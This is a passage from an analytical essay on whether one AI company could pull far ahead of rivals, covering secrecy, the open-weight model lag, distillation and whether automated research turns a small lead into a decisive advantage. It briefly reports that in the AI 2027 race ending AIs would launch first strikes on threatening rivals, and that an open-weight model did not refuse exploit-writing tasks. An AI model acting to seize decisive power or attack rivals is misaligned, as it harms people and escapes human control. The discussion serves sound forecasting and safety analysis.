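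For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It also points out that leaders copy followers. Both arguments are strong for small developers but much weaker for OpenBrain's largest American rival, which has enough compute to run the experiments that turn an idea into a working method.

In published AI research, two teams seem to rarely make the same discovery independently. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at the ICLR machine-learning conference from 2017 to 2025, found simultaneous discoveries an order of magnitude less often than an earlier study had found them in physics. But this may only reflect how fast AI researchers put their papers online. A team that was a few weeks from the same result reads the first paper and cites it, so its own work looks like a follow-up. If companies stop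 publishing, more of them may make the same discovery separately.

### When the leader stops sharing

If a leader only stops publishing, techniques can still spread by the other routes, and more of its scientists may leave for competitors. A competitor that hires the author of a withheld paper can learn much of what the paper would have revealed. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's trouble in keeping people coincided with its tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to scientists. This is only a correlation, because DeepMind's staff had other reasons to leave, including money and low morale.

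Secrecy can also slow progress across the industry, even when it helps the leading company. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how a frontier advances, and predicts faster growth when everyone can see the best solution and make small improvements to it. When the best solution is secret, only those with access can refine it, and everyone else has to beat it without seeing it.

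Tighter security does more to limit how techniques spread through people. In Dean's forecast, about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to important recent secrets through 2026, but only about 200 do during 2027 and around 100 by the end of that year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their defences around compartmentalisation, where each person knows only part of a project and so can take only that part to another company. The strongest versions of these defences also restrict researchers' travel and communication, which makes research harder and gives the best people a reason to work elsewhere.

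Employees can still resign from a company that uses security clearances and wiretaps to catch spies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain adds to the departures when it sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety. A competitor would presumably want to hire some of them. Their knowledge would help it for a while, though less each month as OpenBrain's methods advance.

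When a company keeps its models in-house, rivals can't learn its techniques from those models as products, including by distillation. Companies rarely disclose how long they use a model before releasing it, but their announcements imply a minimum of about four months for o3 and two for Claude Mythos Preview. In AI 2027, the delay between Agent-3 and its cheaper public version is also about four months.

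OpenAI and Anthropic told everyone what they had, so rivals learned that such models were possible even though they couldn't study them. OpenBrain, by contrast, limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to a small group, which would also weaken the four-minute-mile effect. Harms doubts that OpenBrain could keep the secret. He thinks employees and chief executives love to talk about success, and that companies need to show their models to attract staff and investors. He expects Agent-2 to be an open secret, with competitors less than two months behind. So far the leading companies' behaviour fits his view better, though none of them has yet had an AI that triples the pace of its research.

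Secrecy also can't protect ideas that are already public. One of OpenBrain's breakthroughs in March 2027 lets a model pass its internal signals back to itself instead of reasoning only in words. AI 2027 cites a 2024 paper from Meta that implements the idea. Another trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it long effort, and AI 2027 notes that early versions have worked for years. OpenBrain's secret would be how to make these methods efficient at scale. A rival would know which methods to try, but not that they were about to work well.

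### When AIs make the discoveries

Hiring from the leader would help a rival less if AIs had found most of the leader's methods. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't usefully contribute by June 2027, and the best find another week's worth of progress each morning. They could still describe the main ideas to a new employer, but they would have little of the tacit skill that comes from making a method work. Their knowledge would also go out of date faster. At OpenBrain's progress multiplier of 10, someone who spent two months changing jobs would miss about 20 months of progress at the old pace.

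The AIs might also create a new way for secrets to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could show people secrets they have no permission to see. That would undo some of the compartmentalisation, although someone would still have to take the secret out of the company.

Rediscovery is the route most likely to survive, because rivals have AI researchers too. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports a small example from quantum cryptography. An MIT graduate student and two University of California cryptographers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the same problem in different ways, and submitted their papers three hours apart. If similar AIs tend to find similar answers, a company may not be able to keep a method to itself for long. But both efforts used the same model and began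 with a known problem, while OpenBrain's rivals would have weaker models and would have to choose their own problems.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that followers catch up in the long run even if companies keep some innovations to themselves, as long as some progress is still shared. But secrecy can slow catching up substantially, and the takeoff in AI 2027 lasts only nine months.

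## How close open-weight models come to the leader

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so releasing one spreads the finished model as well as the technique behind it. DeepSeek released the weights of V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024, and those of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. V3 scored 133 on the ECI, about four points more than the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

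Critics of AI 2027 cite these models because DeepSeek, with a fraction of the leader's compute and under American export controls on chips, nearly caught up and then released the model's weights. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts R1 as 130 days behind at its release, measured from OpenAI's preview of o1. OpenAI had also published results for o3 by then. According to SemiAnalysis, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. SemiAnalysis thinks that changed in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, which can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

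### The lag in months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model then available and measures how long ago a closed model first beat its score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

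Epoch AI's headline figure is more generous to open-weight models because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times from resampled test results, and treats an open-weight model as level if it wins in at least 5% of the re-estimates. Under this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Both lags are much longer than the 20 days by which Google trailed OpenAI at the end of 2025, a gap also counted backwards.

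Several organizations have estimated how far open-weight models trail the leader, all by comparing released models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses both public and private benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and Epoch AI lists its own hacking results in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models, published its own range for the gap in December, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

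| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, Jan 2023–Oct 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, Jan–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict count |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 |
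| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| ifeng | Hugging Face's range on some benchmarks | December 2026 | 2–5 |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 |

The lag seems to depend more on the test than on the date. It is about three or four months on general indexes built from public benchmarks, and closer to six on hacking and on CAISI's mixture of tests. UK AISI found that the hacking lag, which was 6–10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of UK AISI's new range.

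At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released an equally good closed model, Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka's figure of 93 days also includes the 29 days that had passed since Moonshot's release. In his figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5, so an open-weight model took at most 148 days to match Fable 5, compared with 86 days for OpenAI on the ECI.

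Chinese companies now make the most capable open-weight models, and the lead keeps passing between them. Alibaba's Qwen3 took the highest ECI score among open-weight models in July 2025, followed by DeepSeek's V3.2 in December, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in early April and Kimi K2.6 two weeks later. American open-weight models were closer to the best closed models in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind them. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind.

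These lags put the best open-weight models roughly where AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's American competitors, 3–9 months back.

### Why the scores can flatter open-weight models

Many developers tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much this can matter. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Every model scored at least 95% on three high-school maths tests, so those tests barely distinguished them. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

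Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at software engineering than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report but behind on others. CAISI isn't neutral, since its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the DeepSeek results.

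Impressions of Kimi K3 differed widely after its launch in July 2026. It beat the best American models at coding the visible parts of websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its launch as the end of a supposed lead of 6–12 months. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its benchmark scores came from running it at maximum effort. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, reported that it achieved full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

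A short lag can also hide a large capability gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, already scored 60.

Leading companies also have better models than the ones they sell. If the delays of at least two to four months for Claude Mythos Preview and o3 are typical, a model three to six months behind the leader's products is five to ten months behind what the leader uses in-house.

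However, UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. A low hacking score may therefore reflect what a company chose to release rather than the best it can build.

### What distillation gives a follower

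Distillation requires a stronger model, called the teacher. The follower sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and can discard those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers. The follower needs access to the teacher, a reasonably good model to start from, and enough chips to train it.

Distilling a model doesn't take an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens.

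DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. On AIME, a maths competition, the smaller students fell further behind R1, which scored 79.8%. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On GPQA Diamond, even the largest student scored nine points below R1.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. If it were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have an effective compute disadvantage of 2.5 times. Distilled models also tend to contain less factual knowledge, and the follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

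Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it transfers abilities that some model already has. The leader can distil its own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but no other company sells access to a better model it could learn from. A follower can use the compute it saves by distilling for original research, and that research might put it ahead of the leader.

### How much of the catching up is copying

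On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

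According to Reuters, a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but thinks distillation shortens the last and most expensive part of the work.

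The middle view fits the evidence best. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek can't have trained R1 just by copying it. But Kimi K3 did worst at writing exploits, which American companies try to stop their public models from doing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have trained its model less on hacking.

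American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models, which they can legally download.

### If the leader keeps its best models

In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3, so for about six months followers can distil nothing newer than its 2026 models. It then releases Agent-3-mini, which is a much better model to distil.

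Withholding its model protects OpenBrain only if its American rivals have nothing nearly as good on sale. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but 16 days later followers could distil OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead. Withholding a model therefore helps to preserve a large lead over everyone, but does little for a company that is two months ahead of a rival trying to win customers. To stop followers from distilling a comparable model, all the leading companies would have to withhold their models together or block suspicious accounts very effectively. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

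The open-weight lag also depends on whether companies choose to publish weights. Alibaba has been keeping more of its best models closed, and Meta has wavered on whether to publish its own. The Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source releases. They think the reaction to the proposal was overblown, though they report that many geopolitics specialists consider it important because China could later use the framework to regulate its AI industry. If the best Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would jump even though those companies had fallen no further behind.

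### The open-source objection and the replies

The most direct criticism of AI 2027 on this subject is a 2025 post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, which argues that such scenarios can't credibly leave out open-source AI. Its author accepts that open models may lag by a year, but objects that they pose risks the scenario ignores:

- Nobody can withdraw an open model or reliably keep its safeguards in place, so its risks are harder to control.
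- Open models reach people and states with much worse intentions than OpenBrain's executives.
- A slowdown at the leading companies could make misuse more likely, because open models would have longer to spread before a superintelligence could defend against them.

AI 2027 does mention open models, contrary to what the post says. In the scenario, one matches or beats Agent-0, OpenBrain's best released model, in early 2026. Actual open-weight models did less well. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI, six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. But the post is right that open-weight models play no part in the rest of the scenario.

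Kokotajlo replied in the comments that open-weight models wouldn't be good enough before 2028 to make a "super virus" on their own, and that few groups want to make one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him, for instance, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise.

The post's author pressed Kokotajlo on the later years. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's newest AI can plan the release of an organism that could destroy the biosphere. If open-weight models lagged by a year, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. Kokotajlo answered, without much confidence, that some minor company might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then superintelligent AIs could detect terrorists and limit the damage. He argued that being a year behind during takeoff means being irrelevant. He added that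 in the race ending the AIs would probably launch first strikes on any rivals that threatened them, including other companies, and that AI 2027 left this out for lack of space.

His answer depends on a lag of about a year. The lags measured in 2026 are mostly half that or less. If they still held in 2027, an open-weight equivalent of Agent-3-mini would appear between October 2027 and January 2028, just as superintelligence arrives in the race ending and before it could have spread far. In the scenario, the US government fears that terrorists with Agent-3-mini's weights could destroy civilisation. The lag might well grow during takeoff, as the leader's research speeds up and followers run short of chips, but AI 2027 relies on that growth without stating it as an assumption.

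Open-weight models can cause smaller harms before takeoff. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while fighting off an intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

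### What a model some months behind can do

A follower can take customers from the leader without having the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight in July 2026, and notes that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 costs $50. OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the shift, since most Claude users don't go through it, and SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion that August. Still, a leader that sells only old models would lose revenue to cheap competitors. When OpenBrain releases Agent-1 under this kind of pressure, it also lets followers train their own models on Agent-1's outputs.

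Open weights also limit how far behind a large American company can fall. A rival with plenty of chips whose own model failed could download the best open-weight model and train it further. If that model is six months behind the leader's products, the rival needn't be nine months behind. This hardly matters at present to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are all within six months of the front, but it makes the upper end of AI 2027's range harder to defend.

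Taking the lead is much harder. DeepSeek has published useful training methods, but the leading companies can use them too, and with more compute. Moonshot has probably come closest. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in late October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks later. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

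## Whether automated research turns a small lead into a large one

A few weeks after AI 2027 came out, the AI Futures Project wrote in a two-sentence reply to Harms's complaint about the single leading company that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. Because the group expected such a rapid takeoff, it thought that "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities". Gatlen attributes the reply to Scott Alexander.

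The main defence of OpenBrain is that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. The closeness of the real race doesn't refute this, because the argument only requires some company to be slightly ahead when AI starts to do the research, and one month might be enough. But it also requires that AI speed research up a great deal and that rivals not get the same speedup at the same time.

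### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the gap between the leading AI projects with the length of takeoff. In past races for strategic technologies, the runner-up usually finished months or years after the winner. If takeoff lasts days, a project that far behind won't have started when the leader finishes, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought takeoff would probably last between minutes and years, and that a single project was likely to end up in control.

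By this comparison alone, AI 2027's takeoff is rather slow. It lasts nine months, so a rival one month behind OpenBrain would go through nearly all of it at the same time as OpenBrain. But Bostrom argued that the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough superiority to dominate the world, "even if the takeoff is not fast". His argument relied on what he called the crossover, the point at which an AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. After that, each improvement helps the AI make the next one.

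Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast as the leader. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the change came as a surprise. Without very fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

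*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because each is plausible only if we assume that some important part of the takeoff is fast. Alexander's reply has a similar limit, because it explains what would follow from a fast takeoff but gives no reason to expect one. It can therefore be no more convincing than AI 2027's separate forecast of research speed.

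### A constant lead and a growing gap

The claim is easiest to check with an illustration that leaves out everything except speed. Suppose a follower does exactly what the leader did, τ months later. Both companies have the same resources, and neither copies the other. We can measure their positions in months of ordinary algorithmic progress, where one such month is what a company would achieve in a month with human researchers only. In each calendar month, the leader covers as many ordinary months as its progress multiplier, *m*. The gap is then whatever the leader has covered since it stood where the follower stands now:

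gap = the sum of *m* over the last τ months

With a lead of one month, the gap in progress is 1 month of ordinary research at a multiplier of 1, 10 months at a multiplier of 10, and 50 months at a multiplier of 50. The lead in calendar time stays at one month, because the follower always needs one more month to reach the point where the leader is today. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

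A rival one month behind OpenBrain will have the same multiplier of 1.5 in a month, so in this illustration automation makes each month of the lead represent more progress, though the lead stays the same length. The multiplier doesn't mean that OpenBrain is 50% faster than its rivals, although at least one critic of AI 2027 read it that way and later admitted the mistake.

The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The table shows the gap these figures imply for leads of different lengths, assuming each multiplier stays constant until the next one.

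| At the end of | Gap with a 1-month lead | Gap with a 3-month lead | Gap with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 45 | 57 |
| October 2027 | 50 | 125 | 149 |

All the gaps are measured in months of ordinary algorithmic progress. They are probably a little low for 2027, because the real multiplier would rise between the dates.

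A one-month lead in October 2027 produces a larger gap than a six-month lead did in June. Each additional month of lead also adds less to the gap. In October, a three-month lead gives 84% of the gap that a six-month lead does, because OpenBrain made most of its progress very recently. This helps AI 2027's case considerably, because if real companies are two months apart when takeoff begins, rather than the 3–9 months that AI 2027 imagines, the leader still gets a gap of 100 ordinary months by October.

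The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for half of AI progress. In June 2027, a six-month lead is therefore worth much more than six months of ordinary overall progress, but well under 28. If the rival has as much computing power as OpenBrain by then, the gap is about 14 months. If the rival's computing power is also six months behind, the gap is about 17 months.

### The mistake in an earlier version

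Kokotajlo defended a similar argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), nearly six years before AI 2027. Restating it, he later argued that a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to conquer the world during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He thought leads of that length were fairly common, and that a company might well keep one for the few years that takeoff lasts.

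In the *Review*, Kokotajlo withdrew the step about keeping the lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

Suppose that the leader makes 10% of its progress with its own discoveries and 90% with public ones. In Kokotajlo's analogy, most of the first car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, while the time between them shrinks greatly. For example, suppose the leader is three months ahead when a shared source of ideas makes both companies ten times faster. The gap is still three months of work at the old pace, but the follower can now cover it in nine days.

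The effect on the lead therefore depends on whether companies speed up when they reach a certain level of AI or on a certain date. If a company speeds up only when it has built a good enough AI of its own, the leader speeds up first and the gap grows as in the table. If an AI that speeds up research goes on sale, every company that can use it speeds up at once, and the lead in months shrinks sharply.

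In AI 2027, OpenBrain eventually sells each of its best models until January 2027, when it keeps Agent-2 for itself. From then on, only OpenBrain has a tripled pace of research, and its rivals have to wait until they build something similar. The argument that a small lead becomes a large one therefore depends as much on OpenBrain's decision to withhold its models as on the speed of takeoff.

That decision depends on the size of the lead. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that a closer race would probably make the difference between internal and released models smaller. A company far ahead can keep its best model in-house, which protects its lead, but a company with a rival one month behind is under pressure to release. The rival can then learn from the product or use it in its own work, so a small lead could shrink before automation has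 time to widen it.

Kokotajlo thought that a corporation with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage, even if the takeoff lasted several years. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, but its share of the research could be much larger because it has the best AI researchers.

### How much copying it would take

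Followers can also learn the leader's secrets from new employees, the leader's products or spies. If a fixed fraction of the gap leaks every month and the multiplier stays steady, the lead shrinks by about that fraction each month. A three-month lead would be down to 1.2 months after nine months if 10% of the gap leaked each month, and to about a week if 25% did.

The gap in ability can still grow while a rival gets closer in time, as long as the research multiplier rises faster than secrets leak. In AI 2027, the multiplier goes from 4 in March to 50 in September, an increase of about 52% a month. A rival would have to close roughly a third of the gap every month just to stop it from growing. If the rival closed only 10% a month, it would fall further behind in ability even as it got closer in time.

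But a constant fraction may overstate how much the rival gains. A new employee can pass on only so much in a month, however quickly their old employer makes discoveries. If the leak is a fixed amount, say one ordinary month's worth of ideas each month, it takes a month off the lead when the multiplier is 1 and only about 15 hours when the multiplier is 50. A reader of the *Review* similarly argued that spying and leaks depend on people and so may not speed up as much as technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

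Some of the routes by which methods reach rivals would speed up along with the research. A rival's own AIs can rediscover a method, and a product trained with the newest techniques reveals more about them than an old one. Published work also benefits everyone as fast as it appears. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* warned that openness about science and source code could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. But OpenBrain publishes nothing and sells nothing new for the first half of 2027, so its rivals would depend mostly on rediscovery and on people.

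If the leader has more compute, however, the follower takes longer than τ months to repeat each step, and the lead grows in months as well as in ability. Lifland suggested in the AXRP interview that better AIs would make each chip worth more to the leader than to anyone else, so the leader might buy chips from companies with worse AIs. He expected these winner-take-all effects to get stronger at very high levels of ability, even if the race was close beforehand, though he presented this as an intuition that might be wrong.

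### Diminishing returns

A gap of 50 ordinary months would mean a large difference in capability if AI kept improving at its recent pace, but a much smaller one if the later months brought little improvement. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the same effort produces less progress as a field matures.

Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Project had made an error of this kind in its original timelines model. The model assumed that an AI which doubles research speed also doubles the rate at which software improves over time. But the multiplier only compares AI-assisted research with human research *at the same stage*. In his extreme example, an AI has a multiplier of a million but has almost reached the limits of what algorithms can do. It would make very little progress, though it would make a lot if someone brought it back to today.

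The takeoff forecast used the multiplier more carefully. It estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and divided that by the multiplier at that stage. If humans would need three years, for example, an AI with a multiplier of 5 would take about seven months. The gaps in the table correctly give the number of months human researchers would need to close them, but the ability gained in each of those months may fall.

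In the AI Futures Project's newer model, whether progress accelerates depends on two quantities. *M* is the number of orders of magnitude by which the AIs' research effort rises for each order-of-magnitude gain in software efficiency (the ability a company gets out of a given amount of compute), mainly because the AIs get better at judging which experiments to run. *β* is the number of orders of magnitude by which accumulated research must grow to produce each such gain. If *M* is greater than *β*, each improvement increases research effort by more than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates even without new chips.

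A follower's prospects depend on the same comparison. If software efficiency doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, the leader's software is twice as efficient.

- If *M* equals *β*, the doublings keep coming every four months, and the leader stays exactly twice as efficient.
- If *M* is greater, the doublings speed up. Once they take a month each, the leader is four doublings ahead, or 16 times as efficient.
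- If *M* is smaller, the doublings slow down. Once they take eight months each, the leader is only about 1.4 times as efficient.

Alexander's defence therefore works only if *M* is greater than *β*, or if something other than better software keeps the acceleration going. Nobody knows whether *M* is greater than *β*. The AI Futures Project estimates *M* partly by asking people at AI companies how much better their best researchers are than their typical ones, and estimates *β* from the history of the field. Lifland said it was still very uncertain how quickly AIs would improve through and beyond the human range of research judgment.

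Hard limits would help followers even more. By September 2027 OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the AI Futures Project expects it to reach the limits of the Agent-4 approach soon. A rival one month behind would reach the same limits a month later. OpenBrain would keep its advantage only if it had moved on to a better approach by then, or had used that month to do something the rival couldn't undo.

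### Steps that AI can't speed up

Steve Newman, another critic, doubts that the multipliers would get so high. AI 2027's forecast implies that humans alone would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AI would cut this to about a year, with a speed-up that Newman puts at 250. His objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If 10% of research has to happen at its old pace, the multiplier can never exceed 10. A multiplier of 250 would require AI to speed up at least 99.6% of the work, and 99.6% would be enough only if that work then took no time.

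The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by the time the multipliers are very high, AIs are better than the best humans at every part of AI research, so no task is left that only a human can do. He accepted that compute for experiments could be a very important limit. But he guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times more out of a given amount of compute than a typical employee does, and that an AI might exceed the best employee by another large factor.

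Greenblatt's reply is strongest for the last months of the scenario and weaker for the first ones, when AI has automated coding but not research judgment. Lifland said that the newer model limits the speed-up to something like 15 times, even with unlimited coding labour, because the company still has to choose experiments and run them. A company one month ahead at that stage would therefore lead by at most about 15 months of progress at the ordinary pace. If AIs were slow to acquire good research judgment, its rivals would have time to automate their own coding and reach the same speed.

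Before automation, the shortage of excellent researchers should also keep any company's lead small. Gatlen points out that a company can raise money much faster than it can find and train such people. AI researchers would remove this limit, since a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. A large American rival could then have nearly as many AI researchers as OpenBrain, though they would be less capable.

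### DeepCent and the missing American companies

Gatlen accuses AI 2027 of inconsistency, asking why DeepCent stays close while the American rivals vanish. If small leads become huge gaps, DeepCent should fall far behind as well.

DeepCent's position fits the arithmetic. In August 2027 it is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. It had been six months behind in mid-2026. The theft of Agent-2 had then brought it much closer, before its shortage of chips slowed it down again. As in the illustration, a large leak shortens the lead, and the follower having less compute lengthens it.

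But DeepCent isn't close in ability. It is two months behind, which amounts to 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress (10 for July and 25 for August). AI 2027 puts American rivals three to nine months behind, which would amount to between 45 and about 65 months of progress. DeepCent's 35-month gap is small enough to frighten the White House, so it's hard to see why an American company with a 45-month gap would be irrelevant.

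Part of the answer is that the White House has other reasons to fear DeepCent. China's government has an army and could use its AI against the United States, whereas a second American company is mainly a commercial problem. This may explain why nobody at the October vote brings up the American rivals, but not why those rivals' AIs have no influence on events.

Gatlen suggests two ways to make the story consistent. The government could merge the American projects earlier, or OpenBrain's profits, fame and abilities could compound so quickly that the other American companies fall behind. The scenario relies on something like the second, but it never shows a rival with plenty of chips falling behind this way.

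A more hostile critic thinks the American rivals are missing because the story suits OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. To this critic, OpenBrain is obviously OpenAI, and many of AI 2027's shakiest assumptions would be worth a fortune to the company if investors believed them. In the slowdown ending, the government even shuts down the competitors' projects and lets OpenBrain absorb their staff and hardware.

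A defender of the scenario replied that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, and that the plot would make just as much sense if OpenBrain were another company. The defender also argued that who built the first superintelligence mattered less than whether it had the intended goals. The critic answered that people can leave a company over one disagreement and keep most of its assumptions. The critic added that a story about Google would look different, because Google would be more likely to use a much better model internally than to sell it.

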